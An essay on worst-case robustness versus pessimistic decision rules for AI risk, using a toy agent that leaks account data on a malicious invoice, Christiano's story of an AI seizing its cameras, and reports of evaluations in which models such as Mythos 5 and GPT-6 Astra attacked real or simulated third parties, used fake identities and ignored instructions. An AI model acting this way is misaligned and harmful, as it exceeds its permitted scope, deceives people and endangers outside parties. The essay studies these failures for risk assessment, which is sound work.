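The security expert Bruce Schneier has long encouraged people to think like attackers, but he has also criticized worst-case thinking about policy. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm that came with a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone would mail live ants, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address written on the card. In his view, good engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how someone could make them fail. He blames insecure voting machines, medical devices and internet protocols on designers who were too busy making them work to consider how someone could make them fail.

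Two years later, Schneier attacked worst-case thinking. He thinks people who argue that way assume what they need to prove, because they expect anyone who proposes an action to show that disaster is impossible. He does think that people who propose a change should have to justify it, but that is a much lighter burden than ruling out disaster.

He also complains that worst-case thinking can support either side of any argument. If airlines fly near volcanic ash, planes may crash, and if they don't, organs may arrive too late for transplant patients. The company's table has a similar weakness. Deploying nothing looks safe there because it scores zero in every column. Suppose a critic adds a state in which customers who can't get A or B turn to a rival product and lose 6,000 units. The worst payoff for deploying nothing is now −6,000, compared with −5,900 for A and −5,910 for B, so under maximin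 the company deploys A. The choice changes however improbable the new state is, even though at a probability of one in a million it would reduce the expected value of deploying nothing by only 0.006. To exclude such a state, a defender of maximin would have to invoke Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic.

The two essays are consistent, as an example in the earlier one shows. A student on a computer-security course collected her car from a dealership after giving only her surname, and realised that a thief could have done the same. In her blog post, she also asked whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax. Schneier wondered about its liability and whether its insurance would cover the loss, but he left these questions to people who know the trade. The security mindset makes someone notice the weakness. Whether to fix it depends on costs and probabilities, as in the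 choice between A and B.

Schneier wants designers to look for weaknesses, but he doesn't demand worst-case robustness, which would require that none remain. His essays therefore support the slightly weaker conclusion that people can examine a system as suspiciously as an attacker would without being pessimists when they choose a policy.

Some tension remains between them, because both the security mindset and worst-case thinking rely on imagination. Schneier (2009), in *Imagining Threats*, accepts that inventing scenarios can produce new insights, but warns against relying on it too heavily. He says that if science fiction writers come up with 137 risks, their audience will believe there are more risks than it did before, even if it finds 137 absurd. A designer who imagines the peculiar invoice can send it to A and see what happens, but a policymaker often has no such quick test for an imagined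 scenario such as social collapse.

Schneier's view of AI follows the same pattern. In 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of extinction. He had meant that the risk from AI deserved as much effort as future pandemics, a standard he called "a really low bar", and that it was worth taking seriously without panic.

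### Christiano's method and his forecasts

Christiano has wanted worst-case robustness from powerful systems since at least 2018, because some failures are irreversible. In *My research methodology* (2021), he applies a similar standard to methods for training AI. He wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He proposes a training method and then tries to come up with a plausible story in which it produces such an AI. If he finds even one, he rejects or changes the method.

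In one method he considers, an AI predicts what its cameras would show if it followed various plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In his story of how this fails, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to take over the cameras, which then show a fake future more attractive than any real one. He thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He still rejected the method, because a plausible way for it to fail was enough to rule it out for this purpose.

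Christiano's set of cases is unusual because it includes different ways the facts about neural networks could turn out, such as what they learn and how they behave in new situations. These are closer to states of the world than to invoices. But he is still setting a standard for a piece of technology, not ranking humanity's options for dealing with AI by their worst results.

When he discusses the size of the danger, he takes averages. In an interview the same year, he told Filan that he often thinks about the fraction of humanity's potential that we should expect to lose. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Filan asked whether this assumed that alignment fails, and Christiano said it didn't. If we failed as badly as possible, he thought, the loss would be close to 100%. Since

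$$\text{expected loss}=\text{probability of failure}\times\text{loss if it happens},$$

his figures imply that a complete failure had a probability of at most roughly 10% to 20%. Partial failures would account for some of the expected loss, so the true figure could be lower. He was holding his methods to a worst-case standard while thinking that things would probably turn out all right.

Christiano's hopes didn't mainly depend on the worst-case research either. In a discussion under his essay on methods, Yudkowsky said that Christiano's reassuring tone might lead readers to underestimate how hard alignment is. Christiano replied that his optimism about new alignment techniques lowered his estimate of the risk by perhaps 25% to 50%. More of their disagreement came from his belief that developers could muddle through until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

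He has become much more worried since then. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* breaks down the figures he gave in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The 46% includes the 22% for takeover, 9% for extinction by other routes, such as more destructive wars, and 15% for mistakes like creating a permanent dystopia. In 2026 he estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

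In lectures later that year, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at roughly 50% if developers built AI in the quickest and easiest way they could, but hoped it was much lower in practice.

| Year | What Christiano was estimating | Estimate |
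|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Share of humanity's potential lost, in expectation, through failed alignment | 10–20% |
| 2023 | Probability of an AI takeover | 22% |
| 2023 | Probability of irreversibly messing up the future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| 2026 | Probability that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |
| 2026 | Probability of a takeover if developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |

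These estimates measure different things, so the table doesn't show a steady climb from 10% to 50%. But Christiano says his view has changed because of evidence. In a statement reported in September 2026 (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*), he cited the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He was already looking for worst-case methods when he thought the risk was much lower, so his standard for methods can't have come from his present forecast.

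In the lectures, Christiano said that we should probably slow down now. That advice doesn't require a pessimistic rule if the danger is as large as he thinks. If we raise the chance of social harm in the company's table from 0.5% to 50%, B's expected value falls to $90-3000=-2910$, and the company should deploy nothing. Christiano also said that no statistical model or set of past cases could give the probability of a takeover, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. Sunstein might see this as a reason to consider maximin, but Christiano still uses rough probabilities.

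Christiano also uses probabilities to defend his own research. He leads the Alignment Research Center, which is trying to explain mechanically why neural networks behave as they do, as a backup in case other methods fail. He gives the project about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he thinks it might reduce the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. Someone who looked only at the worst case would see no value in this reduction, because a takeover would still be possible. By expected value, lowering the chance of losing control of the future by 0.4 percentage points could easily justify several years' work.

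### When the worst case is too hard

One objection to this style of research is that worst-case assumptions can make a problem impossible to solve. jsteinhardt expected most worst-case assumptions in alignment to have this effect. He was more hopeful about assumptions based on experiments, many of which he thought would remain true all the way to human-level AI. If he is right, researchers who insist on the worst case could work for years on a problem with no solution while neglecting an easier one whose solution would be good enough.

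Christiano gave himself a 25% to 50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment, and he listed feasibility among his biggest concerns. He still thought it was worth trying. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than working out how it would behave in practice, so he could try and reject ideas rapidly. If no method survived, he would probably learn which simple situations make misalignment seem unavoidable.

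He can also relax the assumptions. When every method seems to fail and he has no new ideas, he goes back to the stories and fills in the details to see whether they make sense. One story, about an AI that predicts everything by simulating the world atom by atom, turned out to be inconsistent because the simulated world would have to include the computer running the simulation. This helped only briefly, because a more realistic version of the story caused the same problem. If a story contradicts something he believes about the world, he may add that belief as an explicit assumption and discard the stories that violate it. Shlegeris similarly defends pessimistic assumptions only until someone convinces him that they make his problem impossible.

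This is a good answer to the charge that the research is bound to be futile, but it doesn't show that many people should do it. In 2021 Christiano himself thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experimental work would matter. He recommended doing theoretical and experimental work at the same time. By 2026 he thought building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods. That is closer to jsteinhardt's position than Christiano's earlier essay was, although Christiano still thinks his own ambitious bet is worth making.

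Relaxing an assumption also changes what the company can claim about its product. Suppose researchers can't build an agent that resists every attack, but can build a version of B that resists every attack as long as some assumption holds, for instance that no attacker ever obtains a copy of the agent to practise on. If there is a probability $q$ that the assumption is false, and the attack then succeeds as it would against A, this version of B has an expected value of

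$$60-0.01\times q\times 5000=60-50q.$$

B beats A's 20 unless $q$ is above 80%. The company can no longer say that its agent is robust against every attacker, but it should still choose B even if the assumption is more likely to be false than true.

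## Judging risk pessimistically without requiring robustness

A company that uses maximin has no such preference for B. It would deploy nothing even if it had an unconditional proof that B resists every attack, because B's worst payoff comes from the wider social harm, which the proof doesn't affect.

Suppose the company has to deploy one of the agents. Under maximin it deploys A, the one that would hand a customer's accounts to a stranger. Both agents have their lowest payoff in the social-harm state, where A's is ten units higher because A is more useful. A's bad input doesn't affect the comparison, because its payoff of −4,900 is still higher than A's payoff in the social-harm state.

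The choice depends on whether a successful attack or the social harm is worse. If the social harm lowers the payoff by $H$ units, B's worst payoff is $90-H$, and A's is −4,900 or $100-H$, whichever is lower. The agents tie at $H=4990$. The company deploys B if $H$ is lower than that and A if it is higher. A company that follows maximin therefore chooses the robust agent only if a successful attack is about as bad as anything else that could happen.

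A refinement of maximin called leximin compares the second-worst payoffs when the worst ones tie. It would select B if the agents were equally useful. But if B is even one unit less useful than A, its worst payoff is lower than A's, so leximin ranks A above B.

Milder pessimistic rules favour B when the company has to deploy something.

| Rule | Deploy A | Deploy B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst payoff) | −5,900 | −5,910 | A |
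| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 4,990 | 10 | B |
| Maxmin expected utility (social harm 0.1% to 1%) | −10 | 30 | B |
| Risk-weighted expected utility ($r(p)=p^2$) | −59 | 30 | B |

When deploying nothing was an option, minimax regret ranked A slightly ahead of B, because the company's largest regret from choosing either agent came in the social-harm state. Without that option, the company can't regret deploying an agent rather than nothing. Its largest possible regret then comes from choosing A when an attacker was looking for the invoice, so minimax regret favors B.

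### Partying before the end of the world

These rules differ even more on extinction. Bostrom rejects maximin because nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. In his example, a change in the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment and destroy it. Since extinction is therefore the worst outcome of every option, maximin selects whichever option brings the most benefit if extinction is about to happen. This implies that we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow", which Bostrom finds tempting but implausible.

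This problem doesn't appear in the company's table because the payoffs there are relative to deploying nothing. Suppose we instead measure how well the world goes overall, and add a state in which the world ends a month after launch whatever the company does, a loss of a million units. If a month of A is worth 8 units and a month of B is worth 7, the worst payoffs are −999,992 for A, −999,993 for B and −1,000,000 for deploying nothing. Under maximin the company now deploys A, because A is worth one unit more than B in that last month. Moving the zero point in a column can change which option maximin recommends, even though it adds the same amount to every option and so can't change which has the highest expected value or the smallest regret.

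Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would exclude the change in the vacuum but not nuclear war, which the company also can't rule out.

Bostrom suggests a different rule of thumb for people acting on behalf of humanity, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This is the same as maximising expected value with a payoff of 1 for an OK outcome and 0 otherwise. Unlike maximin, it favours making a catastrophe less likely even when some risk remains. If the social harm in the company's table were an existential catastrophe, the company would deploy nothing under maxipok. It would also rank A and B equally, because a stolen account isn't an existential catastrophe and each option has a 99.5% chance of an OK outcome.

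### Pettigrew on hastening extinction

Extinction may not be the worst possibility. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) also considers a future in which humanity survives for a billion years and almost everyone suffers. He addresses longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good.

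His model has four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness, so ten billion people living that way for a billion years are worth $10^{19}$. The last column gives each future's weight under Buchak's risk-weighted rule with $r(p)=p^{1.5}$.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | $10^{19}$ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
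| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | $10^{11}$ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | $10^{4}$ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | $-10^{19}$ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donor can leave things as they are or support one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures stay in the same proportion to one another, so making extinction less likely makes both the happy future and the miserable one slightly more likely.

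A donation to the Happy Future Fund has an expected value of about a billion units, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. Risk weighting gives the miserable future almost five times the weight of the happy one, so the same donation lowers the score by about nine million units. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much.

This doesn't require an unusual fear of risk. Someone with this attitude would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species of bird than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. They give the worse half of the outcomes less than twice as much weight as the better half, and Buchak tentatively considers up to about five times as much reasonable.

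Pettigrew's argument has four premises:

1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some attitudes of the chooser's and some that morality fixes.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. The chooser supplies the probabilities and the attitude to risk, as long as they are reasonable, and morality supplies the values.
4. In our present situation, a moderately risk-averse person then gets the highest score by supporting the Quiet End Foundation.

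A stronger version of the argument applies to everyone. Pettigrew imagines the leader of eight roped climbers, who must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree about the probabilities and the value of each outcome. He thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He therefore changes the third premise to use a combined attitude to risk of everyone the choice might affect. Because most people are risk-averse, he concludes that even a bold donor should probably support the Quiet End Foundation.

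One reply is that the model leaves out things that make a happy future better, such as art and science. This reply works for some donors. For a donor with $r(p)=p^{1.5}$, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice if these goods make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. For a slightly more cautious donor, with an exponent of 1.6, even making it eight times as valuable isn't enough. Another reply is that human existence is good in itself, which would improve the miserable future too. Pettigrew answers that we value human existence for what people might do with it, which they never do in the miserable future.

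His result holds whatever the chance of extinction, but it can change if the charities do different things. If both also spend money on making any surviving future better, a fairly small improvement is enough for a donor with an exponent of 1.5 to prefer the Happy Future Fund, while more cautious donors need a much larger one.

Pettigrew also considers the objection that his approach can overrule a preference shared by everyone affected, and shows that expected value can do this too if people differ in their attitudes to risk. Longtermists can still reject the second premise and insist on expected value, but they would have to explain why morality forbids a degree of caution that seems reasonable in a birdwatcher. Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion. He expects many readers to take it as a reason to doubt longtermists' account of value or their consequentialism, and says he doesn't know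 what we should conclude.

Maximin doesn't favour either charity in this model. Whatever the donor does, the long miserable future remains possible, so all three options have the same worst outcome. It would favour the Quiet End Foundation only if that charity could guarantee extinction.

### Narayanan and Kapoor against Tokson

In 2024, maximin came up by name in an argument about AI policy that began with *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do, but there are no cases similar to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records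 of small asteroid impacts to estimate the danger from large ones, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and governance. The third is personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median among expert forecasters was 0.38%.

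A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing that the first was better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and around a trillion under another.

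Narayanan and Kapoor worry that policymakers will multiply such numbers by billions of lives and conclude that they should stop AI development. They want governments to reject restrictions on development and adopt policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader added that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

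Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argued that probabilities can inform policy even for unique or rare events. The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answered that governments can act without precise probabilities, as they already do when they regulate pandemics and genetic modification on rough estimates. He thinks governments can use maximin when a new technology brings a real but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, and he calls AI a prime example of where maximin is appropriate.

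The law he supported was much milder than that suggests. California's SB 1047 would have imposed what Tokson calls "basic safety requirements" on developers of the most advanced models. They would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harms such as mass casualties, take reasonable care to prevent those harms, and be able to shut the model down promptly. Reasonable care is a standard for developers' conduct, and a developer could presumably meet it with an agent that fails on one input in a trillion. Tokson doesn't ask for proof that a model behaves well on every input. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill thirteen days after Tokson's article appeared. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Newsom and several members of Congress objected that the bill addressed future risks that nobody had observed.

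Strict maximin doesn't support such a bill. AI could still cause a catastrophe with the bill in force, and that outcome would be slightly worse than the same catastrophe without the bill, because developers would also have paid to comply. The bill might make a catastrophe less likely, but that doesn't matter under maximin. Bostrom's objection therefore also applies to Tokson's argument.

Tokson also argues that experts can estimate the risk by breaking it into stages (people build an extremely capable AI, it doesn't share human goals, and it drives humanity to extinction), looking for precedents for each, and multiplying the probabilities. For the last stage, he points out that other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed animal extinctions as irrelevant to whether anyone will build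 a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, but Tokson uses them only to estimate what would happen afterwards.

If these estimates are good enough to use, the case for maximin is weaker, since Rawls and Sunstein reserve it for decisions without usable probabilities. Tokson would do better with maxmin expected utility, which works with a range of probabilities. A government whose range ran from 0.25% to 12% would use 12% to judge both a bill and the option of leaving AI unregulated, because both look worst when the risk is highest. A bill that cut the risk by a tenth would lower it from 12% to 10.8%, which could easily justify the cost of complying with it.

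### A duty of precaution in international law

Tokson defends precaution as good policy, while Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires it. They start from the Rio Declaration's version of precaution, which treaties and courts have since extended from the environment to public health, and they see no reason it shouldn't also cover AI.

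Druzin and colleagues then argue that states are required, and not just permitted, to regulate AI's threat to human existence and to cooperate with one another in doing so. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence, which applies wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues think warnings from AI experts count as such indications. They also appeal to the right to life in human rights law, partly because human rights courts already have the power to hear complaints.

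The legal basis for precaution is disputed. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law, and at least one scholar thinks it covers only the environment. A weaker reading is that precaution permits states to restrict a product but does not require them to.

Even on the stronger reading, states would have to act but wouldn't have to use maximin, and they could choose cost-effective measures. Most of the argument includes no standard for how an AI system should behave, but in one passage Druzin and colleagues suggest that regulators should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harmful effects. They concede that shifting the burden of proof doesn't yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to shift it in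 a 2010 case about pulp mills.

### One deployment or all of them

A precautionary principle with a threshold also has to specify what to compare with the threshold. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, takes this problem from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system may add too little risk to call for precaution, while the whole series of decisions adds a great deal.

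Suppose a regulator takes precautions once the chance of serious social harm reaches 2%. Deploying B carries a chance of 0.5%, so the regulator allows it. If a hundred companies each deploy an agent like B and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is

$$1-0.995^{100}\approx 39\%.$$

The regulator should clearly take precautions against the series, yet it had no reason to stop any one company. On these figures, the total risk passes 2% with the fifth deployment, but that deployment is no more dangerous than any of the other ninety-nine. Real thresholds are also vague, so a regulator who knows the total is near the limit can still say one more deployment makes no difference.

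Vredenburgh thinks the precautionary principle doesn't determine whether to judge AI systems one at a time or together. Each system looks worth deploying on its own because it brings large benefits and little risk, but all of them together may call for a ban. She expects politicians to take the narrow view, as they have with climate change. The problem is clearest for harms that build up as AI spreads through connected institutions, much as banks' falling cash reserves made the financial system fragile before 2008. She thinks it also arises for sudden catastrophes if each new model makes one slightly more likely.

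Requiring robustness wouldn't solve this. All hundred agents could pass on every input, and the 39% would remain.

Expected value has no threshold, so it avoids this problem. If each deployment is worth 60 units and the results add up, a hundred are worth 6,000. Strict maximin also avoids it, by rejecting the first deployment. Under Buchak's rule, people can even become more willing to take risks when they evaluate many deployments together. With $r(p)=p^2$, a single deployment of A scores −59, but a thousand deployments with independent results would score roughly 8 each, because the good and bad results largely average out. This averaging wouldn't apply to extinction, since nobody would be left to benefit from the later deployments.

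### Four positions

Requiring worst-case robustness and using a pessimistic decision rule are independent choices, so a person can do either without the other. Christiano holds his methods to a worst-case standard but discusses the danger in terms of averages. Tokson defends a pessimistic rule but asks only for basic safety requirements.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think attempts to make AI models refuse every harmful request are bound to fail, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. This is also a problem for the definition of robustness, which assigns a loss to each input, because the same input can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. A model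 that had to avoid every harmful email would have to refuse the marketer too. Narayanan and Kapoor still consider training models to refuse worthwhile, since it deters casual wrongdoers. But they want the main defences to be in email filters, browsers and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters.

For policy, they recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with unexpected developments. They reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power and leaves defenders with weaker tools. They admit that spreading the technology could release a superintelligence that nobody controls, which anyone using maximin would find hard to accept. But they consider this danger speculative, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They don't use expected value either, because they distrust the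 probabilities it would need, so a person can reject pessimistic rules without adopting expected value.

They kept to this position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to a writer who thinks AI's dangers justify restricting what companies can release. Downes, who disagrees with the essay, lists its objections to such measures: they restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, they burden people who aren't directly responsible, and they bypass the normal processes of government.

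| | Uses a pessimistic decision rule | Doesn't use one |
|---|---|---|
| **Requires worst-case robustness** | No clear example | Christiano |
| **Doesn't require it** | Tokson | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Druzin and colleagues come closest to the empty cell with their suggestion about the burden of proof. But a developer could fully understand an agent's harmful effects and find that it fails on some inputs, and Druzin and colleagues don't say that every such agent should stay off the market. Someone could both judge risk pessimistically and require robustness. For example, a company could use Buchak's rule with $r(p)=p^2$, which gives B a score of 30 and A a score of −59, and also sensibly refuse to release any agent that fails on even one input.

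## What a failure found in testing says about overall risk

A company that refuses to release any agent that fails on even one input can reject A after a single test. That test doesn't tell the company how dangerous A is. For the peculiar invoice to harm a customer, someone has to send it, A has to fall for it, and every other defence, such as a filter that blocks outgoing account details, has to miss the leak. The probability of harm is the product of three factors:

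$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{situation arises})\times P(\text{failure}\mid\text{situation})\times P(\text{nothing else prevents it}\mid\text{failure}).$$

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the chance that A fails once the invoice has arrived. If A has several kinds of bad input, the company must calculate the product for each and combine the results.

Tests mostly measure the second factor. Testers create the situation, so they learn little about how often it would arise, and they often switch off the other defences to see what the system does without them. Concluding that a system is dangerous because it fails on some input therefore requires separate evidence about the other two factors.

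### Random use and deliberate search

Suppose A handles a million inputs a day for a year, and one input in a trillion is the peculiar invoice. The chance that it turns up by accident during the year is about 0.0365%. A always fails on the invoice, but the filter catches nine in ten of the resulting leaks.

Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of an attacker who finds the invoice, as in the company's original table, which assumed no filter. The attacker can resend the invoice whenever the filter blocks the leak. If the filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who tries 20 times succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

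| | Random use | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | 0.0365% | 1% |
| A fails on it | 100% | 100% |
| The filter doesn't stop the leak | 10% | 88% |
| Probability of harm | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 114 |

A fails in the same way in both columns, but the risk is about 240 times higher in the second. This is because the attacker makes the invoice more likely to arrive and can try repeatedly to get past the filter. If the company took A offline after the first blocked leak, the attacker would get only one attempt and the risk would fall to 1 in 1,000, even without repairs to A.

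### Does one failure mean high risk?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran two simulated hacking exercises with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code.

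There were 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or 16%, but that counts several actions from the same run separately. The share of runs with any unsanctioned action was 8%. It was 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs) and 3% for Sol (one of 35). Even these figures are hard to generalise from, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

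The 21% failure rate is also specific to the test's conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. OpenAI points out that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI says it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" elsewhere, so the 21% can't be used as an estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks third parties in its ordinary work.

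AISI then built a larger test to measure how often models behave this way. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They ran 100 simulated scenarios five times each. In each scenario, a model faces a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet seems to be available. They counted how often the model went on to attack outside software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. The safeguards were off again, and this time the internet was simulated too.

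The gap between Astra and Sol is fairly good evidence that Astra is worse in these scenarios. But the 29.2% depends on which scenarios AISI included, and its researchers had asked for ones likely to produce the behaviour. In the ten scenarios that had produced it most often in early tests, Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49 (8%). The 29.2% could also be too low, since some runs reached their time limit while an attack was still under way.

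To turn this into a risk, suppose that one in 10,000 of Astra's tasks resembles these scenarios and that its safeguards miss one attack in 100. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance of harm per task is then

$$0.0001\times 0.292\times 0.01,$$

or about 1 in 3.4 million. That sounds small, but at a million tasks a day it means roughly two harmful attacks a week.

A critic could object that the models behaved badly only because they had noticed the simulation. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of what Astra did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the objection by recreating the July incident in simulation. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After 16 such edits, the model usually said,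 when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. When the summary also included a section with instructions not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has noticed the simulation. This answers the objection well, but it concerns only the second factor.

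OpenAI tested Astra in more ordinary situations and got the opposite ranking. It calls Astra "better aligned" than Sol, partly because of a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol.

Both rankings can be right, because they come from different situations. If we treat a flag and a completed attack as equally bad, and let $q$ be the share of tasks that resemble AISI's scenarios, the two models are equally risky when

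$$0.00063(1-q)+0.292q=0.00135(1-q)+0.063q.$$

This gives $q$ of about 0.3%. Astra is the safer model if fewer than about one task in 320 resembles AISI's scenarios, and Sol is safer otherwise. An attack on software that thousands of people install is probably worse than the average flag, which would lower the break-even point.

Even a 100% failure rate in testing does not settle the other factors in overall risk. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older one in all 11 of its completed runs. Here the network is the system that failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that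 made the attack easier, including that there was no security team to respond and that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Real attackers would also have to get past the models' safeguards.

On the other hand, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. A successful run also typically cost $168 with the newer model, down from $429 with the older one. If an attack is that cheap, more people are likely to try it, which raises the first factor.

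We can reasonably infer a high risk from a single failure if the other two factors are known to be high. This is the case, for example, when the system has no good defence behind it and either the situation is common or someone has the motive and time to find the failure. The inference is also reasonable when the failure turns up in a small random sample of ordinary use. If one input in a sample of 100 fails, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.025% to 5.4%. Even at the bottom of that range, an agent that handles a million inputs a day would fail about 250 times a day.

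A failure that experts found only after a long search is much weaker evidence. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Someone who checked only whether a method existed would have seen no improvement. The longer search matters less if the first person to find a method publishes it, because others can then use it without searching.

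### Does a clean record mean low risk?

If an agent fails independently on a share $p$ of its inputs, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ inputs is $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which says that after $n$ inputs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$.

After a million inputs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, or three failures a day for an agent that handles a million inputs a day. To show that A fails on no more than one input in a trillion, the company would need three trillion inputs without a failure, which would take over 8,000 years at that rate. These figures assume the favourable case, in which future inputs resemble past ones and no attacker chooses them.

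A nearly clean history can be misleading. After some of its Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its internal research, tests and training and found four incidents of this severity, or one for every 120 million transcripts. But when it recreated the most serious incident in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

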